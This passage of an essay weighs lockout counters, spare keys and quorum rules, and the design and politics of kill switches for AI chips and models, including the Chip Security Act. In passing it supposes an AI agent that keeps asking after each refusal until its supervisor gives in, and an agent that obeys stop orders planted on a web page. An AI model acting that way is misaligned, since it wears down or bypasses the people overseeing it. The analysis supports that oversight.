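A service can also count repeated entries of the same wrong password only once. Sending one wrong password 600 times gives an attacker no more information than sending it once, so the service loses little by ignoring the repeats. But to recognise repeats, it has to store recent wrong entries. Many of these will be near misses or the user's passwords for other services, so the record would be worth stealing. An agent that invents a new variation each time would still reach the limit.

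An agent that asks for approval again after each refusal could also wear down its supervisor, even without planning to. NIST describes a similar problem in "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which an attacker sends so many login requests to someone's phone that the person eventually approves one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts systems in which the user only compares two codes and taps to approve. The user must transfer a code from one device to the other, and NIST also recommends limiting the number of requests a service sends between successful logins. A limit on an agent's repeated requests would protect the supervisor but could hold back an urgent, legitimate request.

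### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | What it helps with | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Growing delays | Honest mistakes | The attacker can go on guessing, and can still hold up the owner |
| Separate counters for each source | Lockouts caused from elsewhere | An attacker with many addresses gets many more guesses |
| Authenticating the sender before counting | Lockouts caused by outsiders | Little against guessing, but the owner has another key to lose |
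| Spare keys | Lost keys and keys erased by false alarms | A thief has more copies to look for |
| Reset by quorum | Lockouts that leave the data intact | A group that can reopen the lock can also be deceived or collude |

Schneier, in *Crypto Implementation Failure*, mentions an encrypted memory stick with a fixed two-minute pause after every five wrong tries. This allows about 3,600 guesses a day, so finding a random eight-digit code would take 38 years on average. If Thomas's drive had worked this way, he or a thief who knew his habits could have tested 10,000 variations on his old passwords in three days.

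Delays that grow with each failure are easier on people who make one or two mistakes. If the wait starts at one second and doubles after every failure, a user who gets in on the fourth try has waited seven seconds, while an attacker gets only about 25 guesses in a year. But if the attacker's guesses delay everybody, 20 wrong entries leave the owner waiting six days. The designer could cap the wait at an hour, which would allow nearly 9,000 guesses a year. That is tolerable with a six-digit code, where the attacker's chance of success is less than 1%, but not with a four-digit code, where it is nearly 90%.

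MITRE recommends increasingly long delays that end in a complete lockout. ARIN (2021), which allocates internet addresses in North America, adopted a version in which the lock period grows with each failure and staff contact the customer after a certain number of failures. This works well for an organisation whose customers can wait for a phone call.

Counting failures separately for each internet address would have defeated the eBay trick, because the rival's wrong passwords would have counted only against the rival's own address. But an attacker with 10,000 addresses and five tries from each has a 5% chance of guessing a six-digit code. Everybody in an office may also share one address, so one person's misconfigured laptop could lock them all out.

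A service can avoid much of this by counting only tries that come from authorized devices. Each device would sign its requests with its own private key, and the service would discard unsigned requests. Outsiders then couldn't guess the code or use up the tries. Guards do something similar for a nuclear weapon by controlling who can reach the keypad. Signatures don't stop an insider or someone who steals an authorized device, so the service still needs the counter. An owner whose only authorized device breaks can't enter the code at all, so it makes sense to register at least two.

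Spare keys let a company keep access to its model after losing one key, but each spare is another key that could be stolen. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a year and a 0.1% chance of being stolen. With one copy, the company has a 1% chance of losing access to its model. With three, the chance of losing them all falls to 1 in a million, while the chance that someone steals at least one rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Most companies would accept that tradeoff, although three copies in the same building could all be destroyed in the same fire. For weights whose theft would be catastrophic, tripling the risk of theft might be worse than a 1% risk of having to train the model again. Splitting each spare among several people, as with split knowledge of PAL codes, reduces this conflict between preventing loss and preventing theft.

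A quorum can also hold the power to reset a lock, so that no single person can quietly reopen it. This suits temporary lockouts and backup keys, but it cannot restore a destroyed chip or a key that no longer exists. A quorum also adds components that can fail. One participant in Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast about the failed election, said that "No one has ever made anything easier by introducing threshold cryptography". A two-out-of-three rule needs more complicated mathematics than combining every part, and according to the discussion, Helios did not yet support it.

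Any reset procedure needs testing on the people who will use it. At one university, staff and students mostly used an online service to regain access to their accounts, and *Assessing the User Experience of Password Reset Policies in a University* records four failed attempts for every successful one. An AI company that relies on a quorum to reopen its key store should expect some key holders to be on holiday and others to have forgotten what to do. It can easily check this by locking a test system on an ordinary working day and timing how long they take to open it.

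## Who should hold the power to disable an AI system

The US government owned both its nuclear weapons and the codes that locked them, so if it disabled a weapon, it lost only its own property. An AI system may run on chips that one company designed, a second bought and a third rents, in a country whose government trusts none of the three companies. If one of these parties can switch the system off, the others depend on its judgment.

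Supporters of a switch to disable an AI system see it as a check on dangerous systems and the people who run them. Opponents expect it to concentrate power in whoever controls it, which it could do even if it also works as a check.

### What a code proves

A correct code proves only that the sender has the code, not who the sender is, whether someone is threatening them, whether the order is lawful, or whether their institution agreed to it. A digital signature proves slightly more, but still only that somebody used the private key to sign that particular message.

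Suppose a regulator can disable AI chips, but the law requires its board to hold a hearing and vote first. If the director signs an order without telling the board, the chips will still stop, because they check only the signature. They would also stop if a burglar signed the order with the director's stolen key, or if the director had already resigned but nobody had cancelled the key.

Designers can narrow this gap by making a key expire at the end of the director's term, having each order name particular chips and dates, and making the chips require the board members' signatures as well. But no chip can check whether the board had legal authority to give the order, and a court probably couldn't rule on that until after the chips had stopped.

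Entering a code is also weaker evidence of authorization when more people have the code. The Air Force's own documents suggest that every Minuteman launch crew already had the enabling code before 1977. If so, a crew's entering it was no evidence of an order from Washington.

### The dispute over kill switches in chips

Much of the argument has been about NVIDIA, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters about a bill he was planning. It would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing them from booting without a proper export licence.

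A location check produces information, and people then decide what to do about it, whereas remote disabling stops the chip. Geofencing combines the two, so that a chip stops automatically when it is in the wrong place.

The argument for disabling smuggled chips is that the United States can't send troops or police to collect them from a data center in China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed such smuggling was happening. Researchers who fear dangerous AI have another reason to want a switch, because a government could use it to stop a system if its owner refused to.

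Chinese officials objected before any such law existed. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that the company's chips had location tracking and allowed remote shutdown. It is unclear which experts the regulator meant. The experts Reuters interviewed agreed with Foster that much of the tracking technology was already in the chips, but he wanted regulators to require the blocking of unlicensed chips in future. The regulator may have confused the existing tracking technology with the proposed blocking.

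NVIDIA replied within days with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that the chips contain any of these features and argues that they never should. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

Reber mainly argues that a kill switch is a single point of failure. NVIDIA's chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so a hacker who controlled a universal switch could do enormous damage. This is a strong objection to a switch that works by sending an "off" signal. It applies less directly to expiring licences like those Petrie proposes, because a thief who copied the signing key could not use it to turn chips off.

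He also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption scheme that left the government a way to read messages. The comparison is fairly loose, because a kill switch would stop people's machines rather than read their messages. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way for users to keep Clipper's encryption while blocking the government's access. This suggests that the people a kill switch was meant to stop might also find a way around it.

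Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls them. But a smuggler would leave an optional feature off. A buyer could agree to a permanent switch as a condition of sale. That would answer the complaint about secrecy, but the buyer still would not control the switch.

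NVIDIA has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, but the buyers' fear is reasonable even if they have nothing to hide. NATO allies accepted American codes on weapons that remained American, but a hospital in Brazil owns the chips it has bought and could lose the use of them because of a quarrel between two governments. If enough buyers chose chips from other countries for this reason, the United States would lose sales and would have no switch or tracker on the replacements.

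An official could also misuse the power against a company that criticises the government or competes with a friend's business. If licences expire, the official could do this by delaying a renewal, without ordering anything disabled. For example, if licences last a week and one company's renewal takes three weeks, its chips would stand idle for about two weeks while its rivals kept working, and the official could blame the delay on paperwork.

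### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress has so far moved towards location checks and away from disabling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which covered exported advanced chips, in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defense bill.

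| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Text offered in the House, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Exported chips must have location verification | Exported chips must have some means of checking for illegal diversion |
| Deadline | 180 days after the law takes effect | One year |
| Methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits, attestations by a trusted company, location pings, or others that Commerce accepts |
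| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling | Commerce must study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | No such study; nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing |

The last entry is weaker than a ban. The 2026 text does not direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch, but it is less clear whether the Secretary could require one later. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and parties. Even a law about location therefore gives one official some room to favour one company over another, though a disfavoured company would face extra inspections rather than disabled chips.

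A location ping uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. If the reply from a chip licensed for Singapore arrives in three milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shanghai, unless something else near the landmark has its key and answered for it. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a congested network could have delayed it.

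This uncertainty is a good reason to keep the location check separate from any off switch. If 1% of 10,000 honestly used chips fail a check because of network trouble, a location law would lead to 100 enquiries, whereas geofencing would stop 100 chips. The 2026 text also allows a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before anyone has to report a failure.

Chip makers have questioned whether even tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety Action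 Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips.

Mollman reports that Huang also told the Senate NVIDIA had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. The company had earlier announced optional fleet-monitoring software for customers, which it said only reads data and can't change how the chips operate. TechSpot concluded that NVIDIA could see chips in forbidden places but couldn't deactivate them. The lack of an off switch should reassure honest buyers, but smugglers can decline to install the software.

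Some supporters of tracking think the bill has become too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman, who has no legal background, also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the bill becomes law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would require about $12 million in spending through 2031. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill would include it. Congress was still considering it on 3 December 2026, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein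 in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

### Stopping a company's own models

A company that halts its own model raises fewer of these problems, because it is interrupting its own work. Microsoft has publicly committed to doing this several times. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* sets out a general aim of keeping advanced AI within limits and under human control. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's consumer AI work, said the company would stop developing a system that could "run away from us".

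Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

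In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He said an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

Training a model to accept shutdown will not be enough. The training may fail, and even if it succeeds, someone still has to decide whose orders the model should obey. An agent that obeys every stop order it reads would also obey one that a rival planted on a web page. OpenAI's halt system avoids both problems by cutting off a model's output from outside.

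The authorized person can also be hard to identify. Suppose a bank runs an agent on a model that Microsoft hosts. The bank knows what the agent is doing, while Microsoft may know of a dangerous flaw that affects every customer. It seems sensible to let the bank stop its own agent at any time, and to let Microsoft withdraw the model only after giving notice, except in an emergency, though Microsoft would then decide what counts as an emergency.

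### How many people should have to agree

Requiring several people to approve a disable command makes it harder to misuse, and also harder to use in time. Suppose five people hold keys. Each is unavailable 10% of the time, and each has a 5% chance of becoming corrupt during their term, which here includes giving in to threats. If these events are independent, a rule that needs any three of the five works with probability

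10 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.1 + 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.991.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five holders are available. Replacing 0.9 with 0.05, and 0.1 with 0.95, gives the chance that at least three are corrupt.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough holders are available | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to abuse it |
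|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| Five of five | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Five-of-five fails about 40% of the time, and a single lost key makes it unusable, as the cryptographers found in their 2025 election. Three-of-five looks much better on both counts, but the table slightly overstates its reliability because a corrupt holder can also refuse to approve a necessary stop. Each holder is both available and honest 85.5% of the time, which reduces the chance of getting three approvals to 97.6%.

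The bigger weakness is the assumption that the five people are independent of one another. If they all work for one company, they have the same boss and probably the same office network and holidays, and a convincing fake video of the chief executive could fool them all at once. If they are all in one country, they are subject to the same government.

If there is a 1% chance that one such event corrupts or deceives all five holders, the chance of abuse rises from 0.12% to 1.1% under three-of-five, and from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 100 under five-of-five. The two strictest rules then no longer give much more protection than three-of-five. Choosing holders from different organisations and countries helps more than adding keys, but such holders take longer to reach and may disagree about whether there is an emergency.

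### Whether stopping should be easier than starting

A mistaken pause usually wastes some computing time, whereas starting a dangerous system by mistake may be impossible to undo. This is a good reason to require fewer approvals to stop a system than to start one. The B61 bomb similarly required a three-digit code to disable it and a six-digit code to unlock it.

How far to lower the number of approvals needed to stop a system depends on how much harm a failure to stop would do compared with an abusive stop. In a year with a 10% chance of a real emergency, requiring one approval instead of three reduces the chance of an emergency in which too few holders are available from about 0.09% to almost nothing, but raises the chance of abuse from 0.12% to 22.6%. One approval is therefore better than three only if a failure to stop would do more than about 260 times as much harm as an abusive stop.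 Requiring two approvals would bring nearly all of the same benefit, and would be better than three if a failure to stop would do more than about 26 times as much harm.

These figures leave out speed, which is a better argument for a low threshold. If three people are needed to halt a model and reaching them takes 20 minutes, the halt will take more than 20 minutes, even if the system can carry it out in 35 seconds.

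A low threshold for stopping a system is dangerous when the threshold for restarting it is high. If one holder can stop a system and four must agree to restart it, a single corrupt holder can keep it off indefinitely by stopping it again after every restart. A pause that expires would prevent this. One holder could pause the system for an hour, two could extend the pause to a day, and three could keep it off for longer. Anyone who had used a pause would need a colleague's approval for the next one, which would limit tries even for people who have the right code.

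An expiring pause has its own risk, because the system restarts if nobody can reach the other holders within the hour. For an experiment with a dangerous new model, it would be better to leave the system off and accept occasionally losing a week.

### When stopping does the harm

Nuclear officials classed denial of authorized use as a failure, alongside unauthorized use, because they recognized that disabling a weapon could do harm. Disabling an AI system that people rely on can do harm too. A person who switches off a model that schedules ambulances or runs air-traffic radar may kill someone.

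Even an authorized stop can do damage if it comes at the wrong moment. If an agent is moving patients' records between two databases and somebody stops it after it has deleted 4,000 from the old one but copied only 3,000 to the new one, at least 1,000 records are in neither database. Nadella is right that an authorized person should be able to interrupt the agent, but the software should normally finish or reverse the current step first, and stop immediately if the step itself is dangerous. When a model controls machinery, stopping it safely usually means handing control to a person or a simpler program.

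Disabling an AI system can also be the first step in an attack. If a company uses a model to watch its network for intruders, a thief has reason to disable it shortly before breaking in. Stopping such a system should require at least as many approvals as starting it, and a replacement should take over before it shuts down.

The number of approvals required should also grow with the number of systems a command can reach. A night engineer should be able to stop one suspicious job alone. Withdrawing a model from every customer should take several people, and stopping every chip in a country should take approvals from institutions that don't answer to one another. A company could build these limits into the keys by using separate codes for separate groups, as on Category D weapons. It could also choose not to create a key that stops everything. A government that needed to shut down every data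 center would then have to send people to each one, which is slower but much harder to do in secret.
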